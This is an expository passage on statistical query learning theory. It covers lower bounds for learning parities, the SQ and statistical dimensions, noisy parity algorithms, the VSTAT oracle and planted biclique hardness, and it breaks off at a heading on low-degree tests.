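Multiplying two parity functions $f_S$ and $f_T$ gives another parity function. A bit that belongs to both sets contributes the same sign twice, which cancels, so the product is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two sets. If $S$ and $T$ differ, there is at least one such bit. Flipping it changes the sign of the product, so the inputs fall into pairs whose products are $+1$ and $-1$, and

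$$\mathbb{E}[f_S f_T] = 0 \quad\text{whenever } S \neq T.$$

There are $2^n$ parity functions, and a function on $n$ bits is a list of $2^n$ numbers, one for each input. Uncorrelated functions cannot be weighted sums of one another, so the parities are just numerous enough to express every function on $n$ bits. In particular,

$$b(x) = \sum_S \hat b_S\, f_S(x), \qquad \hat b_S = \mathbb{E}[b f_S].$$

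Squaring both sides and averaging removes all the products of different parities. What remains is Parseval's identity:

$$\sum_S \hat b_S^{\,2} = \mathbb{E}[b^2] \le 1.$$

The function $b$ therefore cannot correlate strongly with many parities. If $K$ of them have a correlation with $b$ greater than $\tau$ in absolute value, then $K\tau^2 < 1$, so $K < 1/\tau^2$.

### What the oracle answers

Suppose the oracle answers every query with $\mathbb{E}[a]$. If the target is $f_S$, the error of this answer is exactly $|\hat b_S|$, which is allowed if it is at most $\tau$. Each answer therefore rules out fewer than $1/\tau^2$ parities.

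In the example, $b = -\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 f_{\{1\}}$, and the oracle answers $1/4$. This is exactly right for every parity function except two. The true value is 0 if the hidden set is empty, because no label is odd, and $1/2$ if the hidden set is bit 1 alone. The answer rules out only those two candidates, however many bits there are.

The learner may choose each query after seeing the earlier answers, but this doesn't help, because the answers do not depend on the target. After $k$ queries it has ruled out fewer than $k/\tau^2$ parities. If two are left, the learner cannot tell them apart, and they disagree on half of all inputs. Its hypothesis must then be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs for one of them. To guarantee an error below 1/4, the learner needs more than

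$$(2^n - 1)\,\tau^2$$

queries. Random choices by the learner don't help either. If somebody picks the target at random, the chance that $k$ queries rule it out is below $k/(2^n\tau^2)$.

Kearns's original proof gets the same count, up to a factor of 4, in a different way. He picked the parity at random and showed that the true answer to a fixed yes-or-no query has variance at most $1/2^{n+2}$. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its mean, at most a fraction $1/(2^{n+2}\tau^2)$ of the parities can move the true answer more than $\tau$ from its average. That is $1/(4\tau^2)$ parities per query. The factor of 4 appears because his queries have values between 0 and 1 instead of -1 and 1.

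### A hundred bits

With $n = 100$ input bits and a tolerance of $\tau = 0.001$, there are about $1.3\times10^{30}$ parity functions, and each query rules out fewer than a million of them. A statistical query learner therefore needs about $1.3\times10^{24}$ queries, which would take 40 million years at a billion queries per second. Gaussian elimination needs only 110 noise-free examples and about a million arithmetic steps to identify the hidden set with a probability above 99.9%. Estimating the answer to a single query to within 0.001 takes roughly a million examples, thousands of times as many as elimination uses in total.

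A learner with fewer queries can't even guarantee predictions noticeably better than chance. Suppose it has ruled out half of the parities. Parseval's identity also applies to its hypothesis, so the hypothesis can't correlate noticeably with all of the $2^{99}$ parities that remain. For at least one of them, its accuracy exceeds $1/2$ by less than $10^{-15}$.

A finer tolerance reduces the number of queries the learner needs, but it increases the number of examples needed to answer each one by the same factor. At $\tau = 10^{-9}$, the learner needs about $10^{12}$ queries, and each takes about $10^{18}$ examples to answer.

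The proof counts the parities that fit the answers, and it does not limit how long the learner computes between queries or how complicated the queries are. It therefore holds for a learner with unlimited computing power, and would hold even if P = NP. Unlike Valiant's argument from ciphers, it needs no unproved assumption, because the answers contain too little information for the learner to identify the parity.

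Random examples contain enough information to identify a parity function. A single clean example, unless all its bits are 0, is consistent with exactly half of all parity functions, so each new equation in Gaussian elimination can halve the number of candidates. A statistical query loses this information by averaging over separate examples, but a learner could recover it by asking about groups of examples. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman suggest the query "what is the probability that $n$ random examples are consistent with exactly one parity function, and that this function includes bit $i$?" For large $n$ the answer is about 0.29 if the hidden parity function includes the bit and 0 if it does not, so $n$ such queries with a tolerance of 0.1 are enough. They also proved that groups of $O(\log n)$ examples do not help in this way, since if a learner can do slightly better than guessing with queries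 about such groups, some learner can do so with ordinary queries.

### The SQ dimension

Parity functions cannot be learned from statistical queries because there are so many of them and no two are correlated. In 1994, *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*, by Blum, Furst and colleagues, turned this observation into a measure for any class of functions. The *SQ dimension* of a class under a distribution $D$ is the largest number $d$ such that the class contains $d$ functions whose pairwise correlations all lie between $-1/d^3$ and $1/d^3$. Later authors usually allow correlations up to $1/d$. The SQ dimension of the parity functions under the uniform distribution is $2^n$ in either version.

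The measure governs *weak learning*, which only asks for a hypothesis slightly better than a coin toss, with an error of at most $\tfrac12 - 1/p(n)$ for some polynomial $p$. Blum, Furst and colleagues proved a bound in each direction:

- If $d$ is at least 16 and no query has a tolerance below $1/d^{1/3}$, a learner needs at least $d^{1/3}/2$ queries to get its error below $\tfrac12 - 1/d^3$.
- With $d$ queries of tolerance $1/(3d^3)$, a learner can find a hypothesis with error at most $\tfrac12 - 1/(3d^3)$.

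The learner that proves the upper bound has a built-in list of nearly uncorrelated functions from the class, chosen so that no other function in the class can be added. The target must have a noticeable correlation with some function on the list, since otherwise it could be added. The learner queries the target's correlation with each function in turn and outputs one whose correlation is noticeable. Each $n$ needs its own list, but once the list is supplied, the learner takes little computing time. So if polynomially many queries are enough for a weak learner with unlimited computing power, they are also enough for a fast one with a built-in list. In Valiant's model, this is false if certain ciphers are secure.

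The 1994 proof of the lower bound takes several pages, because nearly uncorrelated functions do not obey Parseval's identity exactly. Szörényi, in *Characterizing Statistical Query Learning* (2009), reduced it to a few lines. Let $f_1,\dots,f_d$ have values ±1 and pairwise correlations of at most $1/d$ in size. The learner asks for the target's correlation with some function $h$ for which $\mathbb{E}[h^2]\le 1$, and the oracle answers 0. Let $A$ be the set of those $f_i$ whose correlation with $h$ is at least $\tau$. Then

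$$\tau|A| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[h\sum_{i\in A} f_i\Big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in A} f_i\Big)^2\Big]} \;\le\; \sqrt{|A| + \frac{|A|^2}{d}}.$$

The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the last one, each function contributes 1 when multiplied by itself, and each of the fewer than $|A|^2$ pairs of different functions contributes at most $1/d$. Squaring and rearranging gives $|A| \le d/(d\tau^2-1)$. The same limit applies to functions whose correlation with $h$ is $-\tau$ or lower, so one answer rules out at most $2d/(d\tau^2-1)$ functions, and the learner needs at least

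$$\frac{d\tau^2-1}{2}$$

queries. For parities this is half of the earlier count. The bound is nearly the best possible, because a learner can pack many functions into a single query. If it adds up $d^{2/3}$ of them and rescales the sum, the result has a correlation of about $1/d^{1/3}$ with each, and $d^{1/3}$ such queries cover them all.

### Decision trees and other classes

Some more ordinary classes also have a large SQ dimension, because they contain the parities of a few bits. A decision tree, which labels an input by asking about one bit after another, can compute the parity of 10 chosen bits with $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves. If the input has 1,024 bits, there are about $3.3\times10^{23}$ ways to choose the 10, so at a tolerance of 0.001 a query learner needs more than $10^{17}$ queries to learn trees of this size. In general, on $n$-bit inputs, trees with $n$ leaves can compute every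 parity of $\log_2 n$ bits, and the number of these parities grows faster than any polynomial in $n$. The same is true of DNF formulas, which are "ors" of "ands". Blum, Furst and colleagues concluded that no modification of the existing methods, including the popular decision-tree program ID3, would learn either class from random examples if it still relied on statistical queries. Their result does not cover learners that can choose their own inputs, and the same paper gives a polynomial-time weak learner of that kind for DNF.

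The SQ dimension can be a misleading guide to how hard it is to learn to high accuracy. Szörényi's example is the class of functions "the first bit is 1, or the parity of some hidden subset of the other bits is odd". Always answering "true" is right on three quarters of inputs, so weak learning takes no queries. Getting close to the target still requires finding the hidden subset, which takes exponentially many queries. To cover such cases, Szörényi and others defined a stronger dimension, which counts functions whose pairwise correlations are nearly equal, even if they are large. Reyzin also describes a version based on the average correlation within a group of functions, which works for problems without labels.

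All these proofs let an opponent choose the oracle's answers, whereas real data are not chosen to mislead the learner. Yang (2002), in *New Lower Bounds for Statistical Query Learning*, proved that weak learning from his honest oracle, which averages real samples, still takes running time on the order of $d/\log d$. This matches the upper bound of $d$ queries except for the logarithm. Reyzin reports a later improvement showing that the learner needs a total number of examples proportional to $d$.

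For parities, it makes little difference whether the oracle answers adversarially or honestly, from a random sample. Changing the target from one parity to another typically changes the true answer to a query by about $2^{-n/2}$, or $10^{-15}$ for a hundred bits. An honest oracle would need a sample of about $10^{30}$ examples to detect the change.

Researchers still use the SQ dimension to prove limits on learners. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) considers algorithms that must also verify their assumptions about the inputs. It proves that if one type of these algorithms can learn a class in time $t$, then the class has SQ dimension at most polynomial in $t$.

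### Learning parities from noisy labels

Kearns's results left open whether every class learnable from noisy labels is also learnable from statistical queries. In 2000, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman used a faster algorithm for noisy parities to show that some are not.

Ordinary elimination fails here because it adds up too many noisy labels. The new algorithm draws far more examples than it needs to determine the answer, so that it can find useful sums with few terms. To learn whether bit 1 is in the hidden set, it looks for examples whose inputs add up to $100\dots0$. Apart from noise, the sum of their labels is 1 exactly when bit 1 is in the set. For example, on four bits, the inputs 1101 and 0101 add up to 1000, so the sum needs only two labels.

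1. Divide the $n$ bits into $r$ blocks of $s$ bits each, and draw $r2^s$ noisy examples.
2. Sort the examples by their last block. Within each group, pick one example at random, add it to all the others, and discard it. The last block of every remaining example is now zero. There are at most $2^s$ groups, so this step loses at most $2^s$ examples.
3. Do the same with the next-to-last block, and continue until only the first block can contain ones. At least $2^s$ examples are left, each the sum of $2^{r-1}$ of the original ones.
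4. The first block has $2^s$ possible values, so $100\dots0$ turns up among the survivors with a probability of about 63%. If it does, record the sum of its labels.
5. Repeat everything with fresh examples and take a majority vote. The other bits work the same way, after shifting the positions in every input.

With $n = 100$ and a quarter of the labels wrong, four blocks of 25 bits are a good choice. Each round starts with 134 million examples and ends with sums of eight labels, which are correct about 50.2% of the time. Getting all hundred bits right with 95% confidence takes roughly 1.6 million rounds, or $2\times10^{14}$ examples. An exhaustive search would have to test $10^{30}$ parity functions.

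More blocks mean smaller groups but longer sums. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman balance the two by using $r = \tfrac12\log_2 n$ blocks of $s = 2n/\log_2 n$ bits each, so the sums have about $\sqrt n$ terms. For any fixed noise rate below 1/2, both the running time and the number of examples are $2^{O(n/\log n)}$. Testing every parity takes time $2^n$ but needs only on the order of $n$ examples. In 2000 the three did not know whether an algorithm could run in time $2^{o(n)}$ with only polynomially many examples.

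This small improvement was enough to show that a class can be efficiently learnable from noisy labels but not from statistical queries. An example is the class of parities that depend only on the first $k = \log n \cdot \log\log n$ bits of the input. There are $2^k = n^{\log\log n}$ of them, all uncorrelated, and this number grows faster than any polynomial in $n$, so no efficient statistical query learner exists. The new algorithm learns them from noisy labels in time $2^{O(k/\log k)}$, which is polynomial in $n$ because $k/\log k$ is at most about $\log n$.

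The gap is narrow, because a query learner needs only $n^{O(\log\log n)}$ time for this class, barely more than polynomial. Reyzin calls the class "admittedly artificial". The algorithm also stops running in polynomial time when the noise rate is very close to 1/2, for example $\tfrac12 - 1/n$. The lower bound on statistical queries is proved, but the hardness of noisy parities on all $n$ bits is still only a conjecture. Cryptographers have nonetheless based encryption schemes on variants of the problem.

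### Correlational queries and evolution

The split $\chi = a + yb$ is useful beyond this proof because a learner that knows the input distribution can calculate $\mathbb{E}[a]$ itself and needs the oracle only for the correlation of the target with $b$. Nader Bshouty and Vitaly Feldman made this explicit in *On Using Extended Statistical Queries to Avoid Membership Queries* (2002). They showed that any statistical query about a function with values ±1 can be replaced by two queries that don't depend on the target and two that measure only correlations with it.

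A *correlational query* is a pair $(h,\tau)$, where $h(x)$ has values between −1 and 1 and does not depend on the label. The oracle may return any number within $\tau$ of $\mathbb{E}[h(x)f(x)]$. When there are only two possible labels, every statistical query can be written as $a(x) + y\,b(x)$, where $y = f(x)$ is the label. If the learner knows the input distribution, it can calculate $\mathbb{E}[a]$ itself, so correlational queries are as powerful as general statistical queries. If the distribution is unknown, they are weaker, because the learner cannot calculate $\mathbb{E}[a]$ or get it directly from a correlational query. Reyzin cites a 2011 proof by Feldman that half-spaces are learnable under every distribution from statistical queries but not from correlational ones. If labels can be any real number, a query may depend on $y$ in more complicated ways than $a(x) + y\,b(x)$.

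Correlational queries turned out to describe a model of biological evolution that Valiant proposed in the 2000s. An organism is a function $r$ that maps each situation $x$ to an action, +1 or −1. Its performance is $\mathbb{E}[f(x)r(x)]$, where $f$ is the ideal behaviour. In each generation, random mutation produces a pool of variants, and each variant's performance is estimated on a finite number of random situations. If some variants beat the current organism by at least a tolerance, selection picks one of them at random. Otherwise, it picks one that performs about as well as the current organism. A class of functions is *evolvable* if this process gets close to any ideal $f$ in the class within polynomially many generations, from any starting point.

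Performance in the evolvability model is a correlation, so a learner with correlational queries can simulate evolution. Feldman proved the converse in 2008, so a class is evolvable exactly when it is efficiently learnable from correlational queries. In his construction, mutation and selection together simulate an oracle that compares a correlation with a threshold, and such comparisons are enough to answer any correlational query. Parity functions are therefore not evolvable, however the mutations work.

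### Locally private learning

Statistical query learning also has a counterpart in the study of privacy. Some surveys protect people by having them randomise their own answers, such as telling the truth with probability 2/3 and lying otherwise. No individual's true answer can be known for certain, but the true proportion $p$ of "yes" answers can still be recovered, because "yes" appears with probability $\tfrac13 + \tfrac13 p$. This is the formula for label noise at $\eta = 1/3$. An algorithm is *locally private* if it sees only data that people have randomised in this way, with a limit on how much any one person's data can change the probability of each output. Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *What Can We Learn Privately?*, proved that locally private algorithms can learn a class from polynomially many examples exactly when statistical query algorithms can learn it. One direction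 is easy, since averages of randomised data can answer queries. For the other, a query algorithm simulates the randomised reports by generating candidates and rejecting some, with probabilities that it estimates from coarse queries. Locally private algorithms therefore need exponentially many examples to learn parities. If people instead trust a central agency with their raw data, and only the published result has to be private, an efficient algorithm can learn parities from a modest number of clean examples. As of Reyzin's survey in 2020, the equivalence was proven only for protocols that question each person once, and it was open whether it also holds when an algorithm can return to the same people with new questions.

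## The VSTAT oracle and problems over distributions (2012–2020)

Kearns's model covers learning from labeled examples, but many statistical problems, such as finding a hidden pattern in a large graph, have no labels. Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2012) extended the model to these problems in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*. They also replaced Kearns's fixed tolerance with one that depends on the query, so that the oracle is about as accurate as an average over a given number of samples.

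### Problems over distributions

A *problem over distributions* consists of a set of possible distributions, a set of possible solutions, and a rule that determines which solutions are correct for each distribution. The algorithm has to output a correct solution for an unknown distribution in the set, which it can access only through samples or an oracle. Learning is a special case in which each distribution generates labeled examples of one target function and the correct solutions are the hypotheses with small error. In a *decision problem*, the algorithm only has to tell whether the unknown distribution is a particular *reference distribution* $D$, typically pure noise, or one of the others.

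MAX-XOR-SAT illustrates what the extension adds. An XOR clause is a condition such as "$x_1 + x_4 + x_7$ is odd". Clauses are drawn at random from an unknown distribution, and the algorithm must choose bits $x_1,\dots,x_n$ that satisfy as large a share of them as possible. Feldman and colleagues proved that getting within $\tfrac12-\delta$ of the best share, for any fixed $\delta > 0$, takes at least $2^{n/3}-1$ queries of tolerance $2^{-n/3}$, even if some choice of bits satisfies every clause. The proof reuses the parity functions, with the clause as the input and the unknown bits as the hidden set. The result gives a theoretical reason why local search programs such as WalkSat, which flip one variable at a time to satisfy more clauses, do badly on XOR clauses.

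### A tolerance that depends on the query

A property that holds for half of all examples is harder to estimate than one that almost never holds. If the true probability is $p$, the fraction in $t$ random samples typically misses it by about its standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/t}$. STAT($\tau$) ignores this and allows the same error for every query. The new oracle, VSTAT($t$), takes a query $h$ with values between 0 and 1 and true average $p$, and may return any number within

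$$\max\left\{\frac1t,\ \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{t}}\right\}$$

of $p$. The $1/t$ is there because a fraction of $t$ samples can only change in steps of that size.

VSTAT(10,000) allows an error of 0.005 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.0003 when $p = 0.001$, so in the second case its answer lies between 0.0007 and 0.0013. STAT(0.01), which also corresponds to 10,000 samples, may answer 0 when $p = 0.001$, so an algorithm that uses it cannot tell a property that holds for one example in a thousand from one that never holds. To match VSTAT here, STAT would need a tolerance of about 0.0003, which corresponds to ten million samples. VSTAT(10,000) may also answer 0, but only if $p$ is 0.0001 or less.

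VSTAT($t$) is at least as strong as STAT($1/\sqrt t$), because its error never exceeds $1/\sqrt t$. It is no stronger than STAT($1/t$), because its allowed error is always at least $1/t$, so any answer STAT($1/t$) can give is also valid for VSTAT($t$).

The definition is awkward in proofs because the allowed error depends on the true average. With $t = 10{,}000$, the oracle may answer 0.001 when the truth is 0.00135, but it may not answer 0.00135 when the truth is 0.001. In 2016 Feldman removed this asymmetry with an oracle that returns any $v$ for which

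$$\big|\sqrt v - \sqrt p\,\big| \le \tau.$$

Since $v - p = (\sqrt v - \sqrt p)(\sqrt v + \sqrt p)$, a fixed error in the square root becomes an error in $p$ that grows like $\sqrt p$, as it does for VSTAT. Every answer from VSTAT($1/\tau^2$) meets the new condition. Conversely, the square-root oracle with $\tau = 1/(3\sqrt t)$ can replace VSTAT($t$) if the allowed error is simplified to $\max\{1/t, \sqrt{p/t}\}$. For $p$ up to 1/2, the simplified error is at most $\sqrt2$ times the original, and for larger $p$ an algorithm can ask about the opposite property. Feldman notes that VSTAT's allowed error is, up to a small constant factor, the width of the usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion estimated from $t$ samples.

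### One bit from each example

VSTAT still lets an opponent choose the answers within the allowed error. The 1-STAT oracle works without an opponent. It takes a yes-or-no function $h$, draws one random example $x$ and returns $h(x)$. It is equivalent to Yang's honest oracle, because a call to 1-STAT is an honest query with a sample of one, and averaging many calls gives the honest answer for a larger sample.

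The oracle must draw a fresh example for every call. If an algorithm could query the same example repeatedly, it could ask for one bit at a time and have the whole example and its label after $n+1$ calls. It could then collect enough examples to run Gaussian elimination, so the oracle would not restrict it. With fresh examples, each bit comes from a different example, and the bits do not combine into an equation.

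1-STAT and VSTAT can simulate each other efficiently. To answer a VSTAT($t$) query, an algorithm calls 1-STAT repeatedly with the same function and averages the replies. On the order of $t\log(q/\beta)$ calls per query suffice to answer all $q$ queries correctly with probability $1-\beta$. If the query function $h$ takes values between 0 and 1 rather than only 0 or 1, the algorithm draws a uniformly random threshold $\theta$ between 0 and 1 for each call and asks whether $h(x) \ge \theta$, so the probability of a "yes" equals the average of $h$.

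For the other direction, the simulation asks VSTAT for the average of $h$, gets some number $p'$, and tosses a coin that shows 1 with probability $p'$. The true 1-STAT answer is a coin that shows 1 with probability $p$. How easily can anyone tell these coins apart? The proof averages the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\frac{p^2}{p'} + \frac{(1-p)^2}{1-p'} = 1 + \frac{(p-p')^2}{p'(1-p')} \le 1 + \frac3t.$$

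The last step works because VSTAT keeps $(p-p')^2$ roughly below $p(1-p)/t$, which nearly cancels the denominator. The simulation first moves $p'$ into the range from $1/t$ to $1-1/t$, which is always allowed. Over $m$ calls the ratio grows to at most $(1+3/t)^m$. With $t = m/\beta^2$, this is so close to 1 that the algorithm's chance of success drops by at most $\beta$. VSTAT(1,000,000) is therefore accurate enough to replace 10,000 calls to 1-STAT while lowering the chance of success by at most 0.1.

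Ben-David and Dichterman had already simulated such an oracle with STAT in 1998, but they needed a tolerance of about $1/m$, which corresponds to $m^2$ samples. They needed such a small tolerance because of rare events. If $h$ is never true and STAT answers $\tau$ instead of 0, then about $m\tau$ of the $m$ coin tosses wrongly come up 1, and only a tolerance well below $1/m$ prevents this.

### Correlations between distributions

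The lower bounds again come from an oracle that gives the same answers whatever the truth is. It answers every query $h$ with the average of $h$ under the reference distribution $D$. If the true distribution is $D_i$, the error of this answer is

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_i}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{D}[h] = \mathbb{E}_D[h\,g_i], \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{D_i(x)}{D(x)} - 1,$$

where $D(x)$ is the probability of $x$. The function $g_i$ is 1 where $x$ is twice as likely under $D_i$ as under $D$, and −1 where $x$ is impossible under $D_i$. A query can expose $D_i$ only if it correlates with $g_i$, and it can expose many distributions at once only if their functions $g_i$ resemble one another.

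Feldman and colleagues measure this resemblance by the *pairwise correlation* of two distributions, $|\mathbb{E}_D[g_i g_j]|$. The *average correlation* $\rho$ of a set of distributions is the mean pairwise correlation over all pairs, including each distribution paired with itself. For learning, the natural reference is the distribution in which the labels are coin tosses. The function $g$ for a target $f$ with values ±1 is then $y f(x)$, and the pairwise correlation of two targets is $|\mathbb{E}[f f']|$, the absolute value of the correlation that defines the SQ dimension.

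The *statistical dimension* at level $\bar\gamma$ is the largest $d$ such that every subset containing at least $1/d$ of the distributions has average correlation at most $\bar\gamma$. If it is large, only tiny subsets consist of distributions that resemble one another. For a search problem, this condition must hold for every possible solution, after removing the distributions for which that solution is right.

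### Why d queries are needed

The main theorem is that if the statistical dimension at level $\bar\gamma$ is $d$, every statistical query algorithm needs at least $d$ queries to VSTAT($1/(3\bar\gamma)$).

1. Run the algorithm and answer each query $h$ with $p = \mathbb{E}_D[h]$. At the end it outputs some solution. Consider all the distributions for which this solution is wrong. For each of them, at least one answer must have been outside the allowed error, or else the algorithm would fail on that distribution.
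2. Take one query, and let $A$ be the set of distributions for which its answer was outside the allowed error. Write $p_i$ for the average of $h$ under $D_i$, and assume $p \le \tfrac12$ (otherwise use $1-h$). The allowed error depends on $p_i$, but a short calculation gives a bound in terms of $p$, namely $|p_i - p| > \sqrt{p/(3t)}$.
3. Add this up over $A$, with signs $s_i = \pm1$ that make every term positive:

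$$|A|\sqrt{\frac{p}{3t}} \;<\; \mathbb{E}_D\Big[h\sum_{i\in A}s_i g_i\Big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[h^2]}\;\sqrt{|A|^2\rho(A)} \;\le\; \sqrt p\;|A|\sqrt{\rho(A)}.$$

4. Cancel $|A|$ and $\sqrt p$, which leaves $\rho(A) > 1/(3t)$. For $t = 1/(3\bar\gamma)$, this means that $A$ has an average correlation above $\bar\gamma$, so it contains less than $1/d$ of the distributions. The algorithm therefore needs at least $d$ queries to deal with all of them.

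The second inequality in step 3 is Cauchy–Schwarz, as in Szörényi's proof for the SQ dimension. The third holds because $h$ lies between 0 and 1, so $\mathbb{E}_D[h^2] \le p$. A query that is rarely true can't correlate strongly with anything, but VSTAT answers it with a correspondingly small error, and the two effects cancel. The same argument for STAT gives a lower bound of $d$ queries of tolerance $\sqrt{\bar\gamma}$. A randomized algorithm that solves a decision problem with probability 2/3 still needs at least $d/3$ queries.

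The classic bound based on the SQ dimension, a single number, fixes the number of queries and the tolerance together. The statistical dimension depends on the level $\bar\gamma$, so it shows how many queries are needed at each accuracy. For parity functions, a set $A$ has average correlation $1/|A|$ because different parities are uncorrelated, so the dimension at level $\bar\gamma$ is $2^n\bar\gamma$. With 100 bits and $t$ equal to one million, the theorem gives a lower bound of about $4\times10^{23}$ queries, a third of what the direct argument gave for a tolerance of 0.001.

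The new dimension also allows the input distribution to vary along with the target function. In 2016 Feldman applied it to a class of lines modulo a prime $p$. Each input is a pair $(z_1,z_2)$ of numbers modulo $p$, and its label is 1 if $z_2 = a_1z_1 + a_2$ modulo $p$, for hidden $a_1$ and $a_2$. If the learner knows the input distribution, a constant number of queries is enough for any fixed error. If it must work for every distribution, the statistical query complexity grows at least like a power of $p$, which is exponential in the length of the input. Yet a constant number of clean random examples is enough to learn a line, and efficient algorithms can also learn it from noisy labels. This gives a much larger gap between noise-tolerant learning and statistical query learning than the parities on a few bits that Blum, Kalai and Wasserman had used, but only for learners that must handle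 every distribution.

The theorem gives only a lower bound, and some problems may need more queries. For decision problems, Feldman found a quantity that closely matches the number needed. An opponent assigns weights to the alternative distributions, and the algorithm then picks the single query that separates the largest share of the weight from $D$ by more than $\tau$. If the smallest share the opponent can force is $1/d$, a randomized algorithm with tolerance $\tau$ needs about $d$ queries. With tolerance $\tau/2$, about $d$ randomly chosen queries are enough.

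### The planted biclique

Feldman and colleagues developed these tools for the *planted clique* problem. It starts with a random graph on $n$ vertices, in which each pair is joined with probability 1/2. Then $k$ vertices are chosen at random and all joined to one another, and the task is to find them. A random graph already contains cliques of about $2\log_2 n$ vertices, so the planted clique must be larger to stand out. An algorithm that tries all sets of $2\log_2 n$ vertices can then find it in time $n^{O(\log n)}$, but every known polynomial-time algorithm needs $k$ to be at least on the order of $\sqrt n$. Many other hardness results, and some cryptographic schemes, assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better.

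An oracle needs independent samples, but a graph is a single object, so the paper uses a bipartite graph, with $n$ vertices on each side and edges only between the two sides. Each left vertex is one sample, a string of $n$ bits that marks its neighbours on the right. The hidden set $S$ consists of $k$ right vertices. With probability $k/n$, a sample's bits in $S$ are all 1 and the rest are fair coin tosses; otherwise, all its bits are fair coin tosses. Among $n$ samples, about $k$ are of the first kind, and these left vertices together with $S$ form the planted *biclique*. The problem is to find $S$.

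A bit in $S$ equals 1 with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{k}{2n}$, and any other bit with probability $\tfrac12$. A simple algorithm can therefore identify $S$ with one query per bit if the oracle's accuracy parameter $t$ is on the order of $n^2/k^2$. The graph provides only $n$ samples, and $n^2/k^2$ is at most $n$ exactly when $k$ is at least $\sqrt n$.

A second algorithm needs far less accuracy but many more queries. For every set $T$ of $\log_2 n$ right vertices, it queries how often all the bits in $T$ equal 1. Let $n = 2^{14} = 16{,}384$ and $k = 64$, which is half of $\sqrt n$. If all of $T$ lies in $S$, the answer is about 0.0040, because every sample of the second kind counts. If even one vertex of $T$ is outside $S$, at least half of those samples drop out, and the answer is at most about 0.0020. VSTAT($25n/k$), here VSTAT(6,400), has an error below 0.0008 in both cases, which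 is small enough to tell them apart. The algorithm then recovers $S$ as the union of all the sets $T$ that lie in it.

| | One query per vertex | One query per set of 14 vertices |
|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | 16,384 | about $10^{48}$ |
| Samples, by VSTAT's $t$ | about 1,000,000 | 6,400 |
| Samples, by STAT's $1/\tau^2$ | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |

STAT is too coarse to show the difference because it treats the probabilities near 0.004 in the subset algorithm as if they were as hard to estimate as probabilities near 1/2. The polynomial-time algorithm works at the same tolerance, so no bound for STAT at that tolerance could show that small bicliques are hard to find.

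VSTAT let Feldman and colleagues prove such a bound. For any constant $\delta > 0$ and $k \le n^{1/2-\delta}$, every statistical query algorithm needs $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ queries to VSTAT($n^{1+\delta}$) to find the biclique, or even to detect it. Here $\Omega(\log n)$ means at least a constant times $\log n$, so the number of queries grows faster than any polynomial. The bound matches the subset algorithm up to the constant in the exponent. It holds even though VSTAT($n^{1+\delta}$) is more accurate than the $n$ samples in the graph would allow.

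The proof calculates how much two planted distributions resemble each other. Relative to uniformly random bits, the correlation of the distributions for $S_i$ and $S_j$ is

$$(2^\lambda - 1)\frac{k^2}{n^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of vertices that the two sets share. Two sets that share almost all their vertices are very strongly correlated, so a bound on the worst pair would be useless. But such pairs are rare. Two random sets share $k^2/n$ vertices on average, which is 0.25 in the example, and each additional shared vertex makes a pair rarer by a factor of at least about $n^{2\delta}/2$. The paper concludes that any family containing more than about $3/n^{2\ell\delta}$ of all the sets has an average correlation below $2^{\ell+1}k^2/n^2$. The statistical dimension at that level is at least $n^{2\ell\delta}/3$. Letting $\ell$ grow like a small multiple of $\log n$ gives the theorem.

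The bound covers several proposed approaches to planted cliques. One is to find the direction in which a high moment of the data (the average of a high power) is largest, either by gradient steps or by a random walk that favours good directions. Each step needs only averages over samples, so all these methods are statistical query algorithms. By the simulation above, an algorithm that reads only one bit from each sample needs on the order of $n^2/k^2$ samples, about as many as simple counting needs. If the planted edges are only slightly more common than the others, the bounds become exponential. For example, with $k = n^{1/3}$ and planted edges that appear with probability $\tfrac12 + n^{-1/4}$, an algorithm needs $n^{\Omega(n^{1/3})}$ queries to VSTAT($n^{3/2}$).

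### Reading t as a number of samples

These results treat VSTAT($t$) as a stand-in for $t$ samples. As with STAT, averages over a sample can replace the oracle, so a query algorithm can be turned into a sample-based one. Lower bounds assume the converse, that if no efficient algorithm succeeds with VSTAT($t$), then none succeeds with $t$ samples. This assumption is a convention, since an algorithm with $t$ samples may use them in ways that accurate averages do not allow.

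In planted satisfiability, the $t$ that VSTAT algorithms need can be far larger than the number of samples other algorithms need. A hidden assignment of true and false to $n$ variables determines which clauses of $k$ variables are likely to appear, and the task is to recover it from random clauses. The difficulty depends on $r$, the size of the smallest group of positions in a clause whose truth values show a bias under the hidden assignment. Feldman, Perkins and Vempala proved in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* that efficient algorithms using VSTAT($t$) need a $t$ of about $n^r$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that this is enough. An efficient algorithm that works directly on the clauses needs only about $n^{r/2}$ of them. For 1,000 variables and $r = 3$, that is roughly 32,000 clauses instead of a billion. The gap disappears with a stronger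 oracle, which returns one of many possible values for each fresh clause instead of a single bit. Algorithms with that oracle can match $n^{r/2}$ but cannot do better. The number of samples a lower bound suggests therefore depends on how much information the oracle gives about each sample.

Brennan, Bresler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* that, for problems that come as a single object, such as a graph, the result also depends on how the object is divided into samples. Their method applies to the ordinary planted clique as well as the bipartite one. It replaces one graph with $m$ much denser graphs that share a planted clique, and an edge belongs to the original graph only if it appears in all $m$. With 100 graphs, each pair of vertices must be joined with probability 0.993 in each, because $0.993^{100}$ is about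 1/2. Each dense graph carries very little information, and cliques of size $k = n^{1/2-\delta}$ again require more than polynomially many queries, this time to VSTAT with $t$ close to $k$.

### Low-degree polynomial tests

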